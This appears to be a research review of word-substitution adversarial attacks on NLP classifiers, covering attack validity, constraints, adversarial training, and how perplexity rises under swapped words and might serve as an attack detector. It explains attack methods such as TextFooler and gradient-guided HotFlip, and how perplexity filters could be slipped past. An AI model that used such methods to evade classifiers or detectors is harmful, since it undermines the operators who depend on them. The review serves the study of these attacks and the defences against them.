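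An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is. Let $q$ be the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word attack 5.8% and a three-word attack 1.4%. The overall share of valid attacks therefore depends mainly on how many need only one or two swaps. Among the adversarial examples that Hauser and colleagues made with TextFooler from training texts, 11% for AG News and 26% for Yelp needed only one or two. They estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They base their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks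 don't preserve meaning on these estimates.

Multiplying $q$ by itself assumes the swaps in a text are independent. Some texts are probably easier to paraphrase than others, so valid swaps would tend to occur in the same texts. Suppose the valid-swap rate is 48% in half of the texts and 0% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid, twice as many as the formula gives. In general, if $q_t$ is the rate for text $t$, the average of $q_t^{\,i}$ is never lower than the average rate raised to the power $i$.

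Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is too high, if anything. They plausibly assume that readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. They also point out that three of the four attacks choose the most similar text available for the final swap, which tends to make it milder than the earlier ones. But in a one-word attack, the only swap is the final one, so these attacks should be valid more often than $q$ suggests, and they contribute most to the total. The true share could therefore be several times higher than 4%, but even a fourfold error would leave most attacks invalid by this standard.

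### Whether constraints catch bad replacements

Constraints are supposed to prevent such swaps. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the original meaning, with 3 meaning "not sure" and 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked whether two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when only a few words differ.

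They then gave TextFooler much stricter similarity limits, which they set with the help of human ratings, and added a grammar checker called LanguageTool. The results for BERT were:

| | TextFooler | With stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, short film reviews (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Success, short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Success, long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
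| Success, Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |

The limit on the similarity of individual words made the most difference. The success rate on Yelp went back up to 74.6% without that limit, compared with 22.9% without the limit on the similarity of whole texts and 5.8% without the grammar checker.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. Their results partly support this, but strict limits on swaps also leave the search with fewer candidates. Hauser and colleagues object that these limits exclude many swaps that people considered valid. Some failed attacks might therefore have succeeded with good synonyms that the search wasn't allowed to try.

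Hauser and colleagues found a simpler flaw in TextFooler, which compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original. This makes its limit on whole-text similarity almost useless, since removing the limit raised the attack's success rate on AG News only from 85.0% to 88.8%. When they kept the same limit but compared every version with the original, the rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

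To find where the bad replacements come from, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in news items, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* Only 20% of the swaps used a synonym for the original word's intended sense, and 75% used a synonym for a different sense. For example, "commend" is a suitable replacement for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" is not. A program picked the intended sense of each word, so some swaps may be in the wrong category. Still, the 20% is close to the share of PWWS swaps that Hauser's crowd workers rated above 5, which was 21% without context and 13% with it.

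The other attacks start from even worse candidates. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the vector space that TextFooler uses, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 for a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. BERT's top 30 suggestions for a gap contained, on average, only 0.08 synonyms for the right sense. This standard is strict, because a word can be an acceptable replacement even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. Nobody rated the words outside the three groups.

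Chiang and Lee then tested how well the usual constraints separate good replacements from bad ones. For the similarity of two words' vectors, they used a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

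A limit on word similarity would therefore usually reject "banana", but it often allows "urge" for "recommend". The score below 0.5 means that other forms of a word, such as "recommends", tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. So raising the limit removes synonyms before it removes these forms, which are usually ungrammatical in context.

Similarity between whole texts was less useful. It stayed above roughly 0.80 even after Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, and replacing words with their opposites lowered it no more than replacing them with synonyms. The grammar checker LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 of them into each of 1,039 correct news items, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per item. This casts doubt on Morris and colleagues' report that their stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors,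 because they counted errors with the same checker that the attack used to filter its candidates.

### Meaning and the correct label

A swap that changes the meaning can leave the correct label unchanged. "The play was dull" and "The film was dull" mean different things, but both are negative. Conversely, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Whether a prediction is an error depends only on the correct label, so the estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks change the meaning doesn't imply that only 1% to 4% expose errors.

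How often a word swap preserves the correct label depends on the task. A few odd words can change the exact meaning of a question more easily than the overall tone of a review. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 original and altered texts from each of two datasets, and the labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the entailment examples. For the harder task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people were only 71.5% accurate on TextFooler's altered texts, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

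For some tasks, no swap can change the correct label. Tonni and colleagues attacked a classifier that predicts whether a man or a woman wrote a customer review. Replacing words doesn't change who wrote the review, so step 2 of the argument always holds. But the classifier's only evidence is the words, so it may be reasonable for its prediction to change when they do.

People can also look for valid swaps. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words in 170 film reviews. The workers saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt, and highlights showed which words most affected its prediction. They succeeded 86% of the time when they could use any words, and 48.8% of the time when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.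 Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. The table's fourth column multiplies the second by the third to estimate how often each attacker fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
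| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

People therefore found a valid adversarial example for roughly a quarter of the reviews, even though the classifier was 93.8% accurate on ordinary reviews. In one review, they replaced "boggles" with "amazes" and "dullest" with "simplest". The classifier's prediction changed to "positive", but raters still found the review clearly negative and almost as natural as before.

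This is good evidence that valid examples exist, but weaker evidence that meaning-preserving swaps are common. "Simplest" isn't a synonym of "dullest", and the raters judged sentiment, not meaning. TextFooler replaced the same word with "neatest", and the raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. The percentages may also be a little high, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating, which have no clear answer. The human query count is too low because it excludes the queries that produced the highlights.

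Valid examples often look strange. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a survey of 378 people covering nine attacks, participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer. Tonni and colleagues report that the figure for original texts was 21.4%. Such strangeness matters to a spammer whose message must convince a human reader as well as pass a filter, but the classifier's answer is still wrong.

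### Training on swapped texts

Hauser and colleagues think synonym attacks succeed mainly by giving the model text unlike anything in its training data, often with very rare words. If they are right, training the model on text like this should stop many of the attacks.

They tested this with a simple form of data augmentation. During training, they used gradients to find the most important words in each text, up to 40% of its words. They replaced these with random words whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the originals, favouring the less similar ones, and trained BERT on both versions with the same label. When the model was in use, they also made eight copies of each text with 40% of the words randomly replaced, added up the model's scores for the copies and chose the label with the highest total.

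| Defence | AG News: TextFooler's success | AG News: ordinary accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler's success | Yelp: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | 94.57% | 90.47% | 97.31% |
| Augmentation | 52.37% | 94.82% | 29.79% | 97.10% |
| Augmentation and averaging | 3.93% | 93.84% | 4.37% | 96.59% |
| Averaging alone | 10.32% | 87.89% | 6.07% | 94.50% |

To get the figures with averaging, Hauser and colleagues first ran an attack that searched for swaps that fooled the model without averaging, then averaged the scores for those texts. An attacker who could query the complete system might do much better. On AG News, 52.37% is therefore a fairer measure of the defence against a determined attacker than 3.93%.

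Averaging may work so well because the altered text is unfamiliar, but another possible reason is that an attack stops as soon as the label changes. The altered text therefore often lies just past the point where the classifier switches labels. Morris and colleagues list ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on BERT. Nine succeeded, and in seven of those the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was below 66%. Almost any further change might bring back the original label. Hauser and colleagues found that replacing 5% of the tokens with [MASK] undid 63% of the successful attacks on AG News.

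Augmentation alone is a better test of their explanation, and it prevented about two fifths of the successful attacks on AG News and two thirds on Yelp. But the extra training both makes odd words familiar and teaches the model that swapping them in shouldn't change the label, so the improvement doesn't show which of these mattered.

Adversarial training goes further and uses the output of an attack as training data. Morris and colleagues used it in their TextAttack paper to train an LSTM to classify film reviews. They replaced the original training texts with attacked versions and updated those versions as the model changed. DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words.

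| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under DeepWordBug | Under HotFlip's word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30% | 2.23% | 23.46% | 64.57% |
| Against DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.16% | 13.42% | 44.74% | 66.87% |
| Against TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.85% | 29.63% | 40.09% | 55.75% |

Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack by 27 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 15 points. It also lowered accuracy under HotFlip, which limits replacements more strictly. A model trained to keep the same prediction after swaps as loose as TextFooler's may also keep it after changes in wording that should alter it.

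The cost is much lower when the original texts stay in the training data. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, did this with A2T, a cheaper synonym attack that ranks words by gradient and has stricter limits than TextFooler. They attacked only a fifth of the training texts in each round. For BERT, the results were:

| Dataset | A2T's success, before and after | TextFooler's success, before and after | Ordinary accuracy, before and after |
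|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 93.97% → 94.49% |
| Short film reviews | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 85.40% → 85.61% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 96.34% → 96.68% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 90.29% → 90.16% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and the models became much more robust to A2T. Their robustness to TextFooler improved substantially only on long film reviews, so training on one kind of swap gives limited protection against looser ones.

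Other attempts gave mixed results. In their re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to the training data for short film reviews and found no significant change in robustness over five training runs. Hauser and colleagues did the same for two datasets. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG News but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. A method that creates new adversarial examples throughout training reduced the success rate on AG News to 34.5%, but it took 160 hours, compared with five and a half for Hauser and colleagues' own augmentation, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points.

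Training on invalid adversarial examples can lower a model's accuracy. When Yoo and Qi took replacement words from BERT's predictions instead of a synonym space, accuracy on ordinary examples fell on all four datasets, including from 90.29% to 87.87% on SNLI. They suspect that many of these replacements changed the correct label, so the training data contained wrong labels. The same flaw can distort a comparison between models. This version of the attack succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT (81.5% and 76.6% on long film reviews), although RoBERTa is the more accurate classifier. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may have correctly changed its prediction more often when a replacement changed the correct label, and each such change was counted as a successful attack.

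## How perplexity rises when words are swapped

Someone has to judge the correct answer to decide whether a changed label is an error. Perplexity requires no such judgement, because a language model calculates it from the text alone. But a rise in perplexity combines two effects of a swap, and published figures rarely separate them.

### Two parts of the rise

A new word may be improbable in its position. It may also make the unchanged words after it harder to predict, because the language model now reads them in a damaged context. Let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ the altered text and $R$ the set of positions where the attacker replaced a token. If both texts have $T$ tokens, the rise in negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

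$$\Delta\mathrm{NLL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in R} \ln \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(x'_t \mid x'_{<t})} \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \notin R} \ln \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x'_{<t})}$$

The first sum covers the inserted words, and the second covers the unchanged ones. Some terms can be negative. For example, replacing "film" with "banana" makes a later "peel" easier to predict.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with an average surprise ($-\ln p$) of 3.9 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Its perplexity is $e^{3.9} \approx 49$. An attacker replaces five tokens with words that cost 12 nats each. If the other 95 tokens are as easy to predict as before, then

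$$\mathrm{NLL} = 0.05 \times 12 + 0.95 \times 3.9 = 4.305, \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{4.305} \approx 74$$

The swapped tokens alone therefore raise perplexity by half. If the damaged context also adds 0.4 nats to each unchanged token, the NLL is 4.685 and perplexity is 108. Each unchanged token is only slightly harder to predict, but there are 19 times as many unchanged tokens as swapped ones, so together they add 0.38 nats to the average, nearly as much as the 0.405 nats from the swapped tokens.

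### Six ways to damage Wikipedia text

The most detailed recent figures come from a September 2026 study by Chan and colleagues. They took 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and altered them in six ways. They measured the NLL of the results with four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The figures below are for the smallest GPT-2, which had an NLL of 3.917 on the original passages, a perplexity of about 50. The perplexities in brackets are the exponentials of the average NLLs.

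| Change | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 4.212 (67) | 5.427 (230) | 6.069 (430) |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.372 (79) | 6.016 (410) | 6.929 (1,020) |
| Random words | 4.674 (107) | 7.376 (1,600) | 8.561 (5,200) |
| Random tokens | 4.806 (122) | 8.569 (5,300) | 10.238 (28,000) |
| Keyboard typos | 5.908 (370) | 7.194 (1,330) | 6.963 (1,060) |
| Random characters | 6.096 (440) | 7.213 (1,360) | 6.732 (840) |

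The same percentage changes more words in some rows than in others. Changing 5% of the characters alters about 23% of five-letter words, which helps explain why typos raise perplexity so much at the lowest rate. The synonyms come from WordNet, which has no entries for words such as "the", so the share of words changed may be lower than the stated rate.

Replacing 5% of the words with random words doubled perplexity, while replacing them with synonyms raised it by about a third. At 30%, perplexity was seven times as high with random words as with synonyms. A synonym usually fits its position better and leaves more of the context intact, so both the swapped word and the words around it should add less to perplexity.

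Chan and colleagues averaged over every token of the altered text, including the inserted ones, so their NLL combines the improbability of the inserted tokens with the damage to the context. If the inserted tokens are drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, their average NLL is at least $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats, a minimum reached only if the model treats all tokens as equally likely. At a rate of 30%, the inserted tokens therefore account for at least 2.07 of the 4.65 nats by which the NLL rose, and damage to the context accounts for at most 55% of the rise.

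The random tokens very probably make the unchanged tokens harder to predict. If the unchanged tokens still had an average loss of 3.917 nats, the random ones would need an average loss of 19.4 nats to produce the measured total. That corresponds to a probability of one in 270 million, some 5,000 times lower than an even spread over the vocabulary would give.

Random tokens raised the NLL more than random words did, although both changed GPT-2's continuation of the text by about the same amount. The difference may come mostly from how unlikely the inserted tokens themselves are. The random words were all alphabetic, whereas a random token can be a symbol or a word fragment, and rarer pieces of text tend to be less likely in any context.

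### Tokens chosen to raise the NLL

An attacker can look for the replacements that raise the NLL most. Chan and colleagues tested this with a version of HotFlip, the gradient-guided attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues. They picked positions at random and used the gradient to list the 50 most promising replacements for each. They then ran the model on the candidates and kept the one that gave the whole passage the highest NLL, as long as it was higher than before the swap. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions.

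| Model | Random, 5% | Chosen, 5% | Random, 30% | Chosen, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

The chosen tokens raised perplexity more than random tokens did in every case. For the smallest GPT-2 at 30%, perplexity was about 62,000 with chosen tokens and about 5,000 with random ones. Most of this increase came from testing the candidates. When Chan and colleagues used only the gradient's first suggestion, the NLL was 8.91, not much higher than the 8.52 for random tokens. With a list of 100 candidates, it reached 11.65. This supports Roth and colleagues' doubts about how well a gradient predicts the effect of replacing a whole token.

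A chosen token can raise the NLL by being extremely improbable itself or by making later tokens less probable, and the attack's score counts both equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-2's continuation changed by 0.64 with the chosen tokens and by 0.57 with the random ones, a small difference compared with the twelvefold rise in perplexity. This suggests that much of the extra NLL may come from the inserted tokens themselves. The evidence is weak because the scale leaves little room for a further rise once two continuations have almost nothing in common.

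The attack also didn't search for the best positions to swap. A greedy search that tests every position, like the one in the "banana" attack, could find more damaging swaps at the same rate.

### Damage to the context alone

To measure only the second part, a researcher alters the context and records how well the model predicts words that haven't changed. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, use the term lossy-context surprisal for this quantity. If $f$ is the function that damages the context, the surprisal of word $w_i$ is

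$$I_{\text{lossy}}(w_i) = -\ln p\big(w_i \mid f(w_0, \dots, w_{i-1})\big)$$

When the tokenizer splits a word, they add up the surprisal of its pieces.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) ran an early set of such experiments on an LSTM language model, using Wall Street Journal and Wikipedia articles. The model used about 200 tokens of context on average. Shuffling the words within a 20-token stretch seriously hurt its predictions only when those were the most recent 20 tokens, and word order made no difference beyond 50 tokens. The choice of distant words still mattered, because replacing them with random text raised the loss.

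They then deleted words from the context but kept the five tokens just before the predicted word. Deleting all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) raised perplexity by about 65%, while deleting the same number of random tokens raised it by 17%. Deleting all the function words raised it by about 15%, roughly as much as deleting that many random words. When they kept the nearest 20 tokens, only deleting the content words had a sizeable effect.

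These results suggest that an attacker who wants to disturb later predictions should replace content words close to them. The model also predicted common words about as well with 50 tokens of context as with more, but it needed over 200 for less frequent words.

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared swaps with deletions. When the word to be predicted had already occurred within the last 50 tokens, replacing the earlier occurrence with another word did more harm than deleting it. A wrong word can mislead the model as well as remove information. Leaving a blank, by hiding a word but keeping its position, may do less harm than either. When Yang and colleagues tested their small GPT-2 models on grammar, hiding function words this way lowered the scores less than deleting them. The model has learned what usually follows a word such as "banana", so swapping in that word is not the same as leaving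 a blank.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* leaves open why damaged text makes prediction harder. The missing words may have carried information, or the model may cope badly with a kind of text it never saw in training. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated these explanations with a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. They damaged 512 tokens of context and trained a new model on text with that kind of damage, so that it would not be unfamiliar. If $L_f$ is the resulting NLL, $L_{\text{full}}$ the NLL with intact context and $L_{\text{none}}$ the NLL without those 512 tokens, the share of usable information that the damage removes is

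$$A = \frac{L_f - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

For the 256 tokens that followed the damaged stretch, the results were:

| Damage to the earlier context | Usable information removed |
|---|---|
| Delete everything except nouns and verbs | 13% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% |
| Delete everything except nouns | 20% |
| Shuffle all words | 41% |
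| Replace with earlier text from the same article | 55% |

When O'Connor and Andreas instead applied the same deletions to a model that had not been trained on them, the loss was much greater, so much of the harm came from unfamiliar text rather than missing information. An attacker benefits from both effects, because the victim model has usually not been trained on text full of swapped words. These percentages are also shares of a small total, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

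Other work on transformers also finds that changes near the predicted word matter most. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a proof that, for a certain class of transformers, changing a small enough share of a prompt's tokens leaves the most likely next token the same. In its experiments, models continued sequences of 0s and 1s, and changes early in the sequence had almost no effect on the next token. The probabilities may still change, however, and the NLL depends on them.

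The effect varies in size between models. In Dangal and Shakya's experiments, replacing nearby prepositions with line breaks lowered the probability of a later content word by an average of 0.088 in OPT-1.3B, 0.028 in GPT-2 and 0.012 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), a test of chat models, also leaves the inserted words out of its measurements. While a model is writing an answer, a program replaces every "the" with an odd word, such as "scarf". The benchmark then compares the surprisal of the tokens after each swap with the average for an undisturbed answer. The model generates those later tokens itself, so they can fit the altered context, whereas the later words in an attack on a fixed text stay the same.

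### The same word many times

Most of these experiments inserted a different word each time. The "banana" attack inserts the same word every time, and a language model can pick up the pattern, so the twentieth "banana" in a film review may raise perplexity much less than the first.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, tested this kind of learning in four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They repeated a sentence of random tokens 20 times, each time keeping some tokens and replacing the rest with new random ones. Even a single kept token became more probable with each repetition. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. In Wikipedia text, a word is also more likely to occur again the more often it has already occurred, so the models may have learned this pattern from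 their training data. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) and *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) report the same rise in probability for whole phrases that recur.

The kept token in the experiment by Yan and colleagues came back at regular intervals, which makes it easier to predict than a "banana" at irregular positions. But even irregular copies become cheaper if the model learns how frequent they are. Suppose "banana" has replaced a share $r$ of all tokens, and the model gives it a probability of $r$ at every position. Each copy then costs $-\ln r$. The model has only $1 - r$ left for all other tokens, so each unchanged token costs an extra $-\ln(1-r)$. If an unchanged token would otherwise cost $c$, the total is

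$$\mathrm{NLL}(r) = (1-r)\,c - r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

If the swaps don't damage the context, $c$ stays at 3.9. The NLL then peaks when $r = 1/(1+e^{c})$, or about 2%, and the highest perplexity is $e^{c} + 1$. The attack would raise perplexity from 49.4 to at most 50.4.

In reality, swaps also damage the context. The next table adds an invented penalty for this damage. With random words at 12 nats each, the first two penalties give about the same perplexities that Chan and colleagues measured for random words at 5% and 30%.

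| Share replaced | Extra cost per unchanged token | Perplexity, random words | Perplexity, one learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 108 | 72 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1,600 | 81 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 8,500 | 42 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 98,000 | 2.8 |

As more words are swapped for the same word, perplexity rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value. A text that is half "banana" would be easier to predict than the original. The two news items that withstood the "banana" attack ended up about two thirds "banana", so their perplexity might have been lower after the attack than before. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives a similar explanation for why perplexity failed as a measure of coherence in its experiments. If a token has occurred 20 times in a row, a language model will give a high probability to another copy, so nonsense can have a low perplexity.

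The calculation assumes that the model assigns "banana" a probability matching its frequency from the start. In a short text with three or four copies, the model may still assign each one a very low probability, and perplexity would rise much as it does with random words.

No published experiment appears to have measured perplexity as copies of one word gradually replace more and more of a text. The closest is a test in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, which replaces up to 5% of the words with "AAA". At 5%, 1,023 of 20,000 words had been replaced, and the perplexities of four versions of the model had risen by 56% to 60%. The models read the text in blocks of at most 512 tokens, so a block would have contained about 20 copies of "AAA".

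That is only half the 113% rise that Chan and colleagues found for GPT-2 with 5% random words, as one would expect if later copies of "AAA" are easier to predict. But the "AAA" models had trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so they may have used context less and been less affected by damage to it. "AAA" itself also still added to perplexity. If the models had fully learned its frequency and the context had not suffered, perplexity would hardly have changed.

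*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) gives models a list of nouns twice and divides the average surprisal on the second list by that on the first. A simple, direct test for word swaps would be to divide the surprisal of the tenth "banana" by that of the first, and separately record the NLL of the unchanged words as the share of "banana" grows.

### Low perplexity and good attacks

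Many researchers use perplexity to judge how natural an attacked text is. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors of machine-written text, treats a smaller change in GPT-2's perplexity as a sign of better quality. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, warn against this with three short sentences:

| Sentence | GPT-2 perplexity |
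|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

Changing "good" to "bad" less than doubles perplexity, even though it reverses the correct label. The misspelling "goodd" leaves the label unchanged but raises perplexity nearly eightfold, so an attacker who kept only the text with the lower perplexity would discard the valid example.

The same problem affects comparisons between whole attacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the perplexity of texts from 11 attacks on BERT classifiers, including their own attack, Charmer, which changes one character at a time. The table gives some of their results for AG News, along with Hauser and colleagues' average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well individual swaps preserved meaning in context.

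| Attack | Changes | Success rate | GPT-2 perplexity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words | 17.1% | 78 | 1.85 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 29.9% | 118 | 2.55 |
| TextFooler | Words | 79.0% | 334 | 3.47 |
| Charmer | Characters | 98.5% | 161 | Not rated |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 60.5% | 483 | Not rated |

Among the three word-swap attacks, those with higher perplexity preserved meaning better. BAE and BERT-Attack choose words that fit the surrounding text, regardless of meaning. The comparison is rough. BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.4% of news items in the test by Hauser and colleagues, so the two groups probably ran it with different settings. The perplexities may reflect how many words each attack changed as well as which words it chose.

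Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so the same change raises it less in a long text than in a short one. In "This film is good", counted as four tokens, changing "good" to "bad" adds about 2.2 nats in total. Spread over 100 tokens, 2.2 nats would raise perplexity by only 2%. This probably helps explain why texts altered by Charmer had an average perplexity of 161 on AG News but 569 on single sentences from film reviews. On the news items, Charmer made fewer than four single-character edits on average, while TextFooler's changes amounted to 53.

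In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) replaced between 1 and 32 tokens in passages of about 100 tokens whose original perplexity was between 90 and 100. They drew each replacement at random from the words that RoBERTa ranked as most likely. Perplexity rose with the number of replacements, and it rose faster when the list of candidates was longer. A fair comparison of two attacks would therefore use texts of the same length and the same number of replacements.

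Even without an attack, perplexity is a poor guide to quality. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) examines systems that send easy questions to a weak language model and hard ones to a strong model. An answer's perplexity was almost useless for telling which model had written it.

A language model also processes text differently from a person. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared GPT-2's surprisal with how long people looked at each word. The largest GPT-2 predicted reading times better with only the preceding word as context than with the whole sentence up to that point. A rise in NLL caused by damage to more distant context may therefore overstate how much a swap disturbs a human reader.

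### Swaps and tokenizers

Perplexity can be misleading, even with a single model, if a swap changes the number of tokens. A text of ten words and ten tokens at 3.9 nats each totals 39 nats. An attacker replaces one word with a rare word that contributes 12 nats, which raises the total to 47.1. One tokenizer keeps the rare word as a single token, so the average rises to 4.71 nats per token. Another splits it into three tokens of 9, 2 and 1 nats, so the average rises only to about 3.93.

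| | Tokens | Total surprise | NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 39.0 | 3.90 | 49 |
| Rare word as one token | 10 | 47.1 | 4.71 | 111 |
| Rare word as three tokens | 12 | 47.1 | 3.93 | 51 |

The text is equally improbable in both cases, but perplexity barely changes in the second, because the last pieces of a split word are often easy to predict from the first and lower the average surprisal per token.

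This probably also explains the odd drop in NLL that Chan and colleagues found for random characters as the rate rose from 30% to 50%. Heavy noise breaks words into many short tokens. If the model assigns equal probability to roughly 80 characters, a random one adds about 4.4 nats, much less than a random token from the whole vocabulary. So the total surprise of the text can keep growing while the average per token falls.

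To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers often divide by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer cuts it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for bits per byte, where $B$ is the number of bytes:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{T}{B} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

If the original text has 50 bytes and the altered one has 55, the swap raises the surprise per byte from 1.13 to 1.24 with either tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also suggests averaging the total surprise over words, which gives a perplexity of 111 with either tokenizer.

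These remedies are imperfect. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists as a myth the belief that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer, and cites seven works that rely on that belief. One problem is that a model gives some probability to several ways of splitting the same text into tokens, but the usual calculation counts only one of them.

Vocabulary size particularly complicates comparisons of random swaps. In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, replacing 50% of the tokens at random raised the NLL of the Qwen2.5 models by 1.30 nats more than that of the GPT-2 models. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, three times as many as GPT-2's, so the minimum average NLL of a random token is 1.1 nats higher. With half the tokens replaced, this could account for about 0.55 of the 1.30 nats. Chan and colleagues caution that such differences don't show which family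 of models is more robust.

### Perplexity as an alarm

Since most swaps raise perplexity, a developer might use perplexity to detect attacked texts before they reach a classifier. The simplest detector flags every text whose perplexity is above a fixed threshold. It can't measure the rise because it doesn't have the original text, which a researcher would have. It can only use the perplexity of the text it receives, and perplexity varies a great deal among ordinary texts.

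The results of Chan and colleagues make it possible to estimate how well this would work. The NLL of the clean Wikipedia passages had a standard deviation of 0.383 around its mean of 3.917. If the values follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 4.55, or a perplexity of 94, would flag 5% of the clean passages. With the same assumption for the altered passages, it would catch the following shares:

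| Change | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 5% |
| 5% synonyms | 21% |
| 5% random words | 62% |
| 5% random tokens | 67% |
| 5% tokens chosen to raise the NLL | 95% |
| 30% synonyms | 98% |

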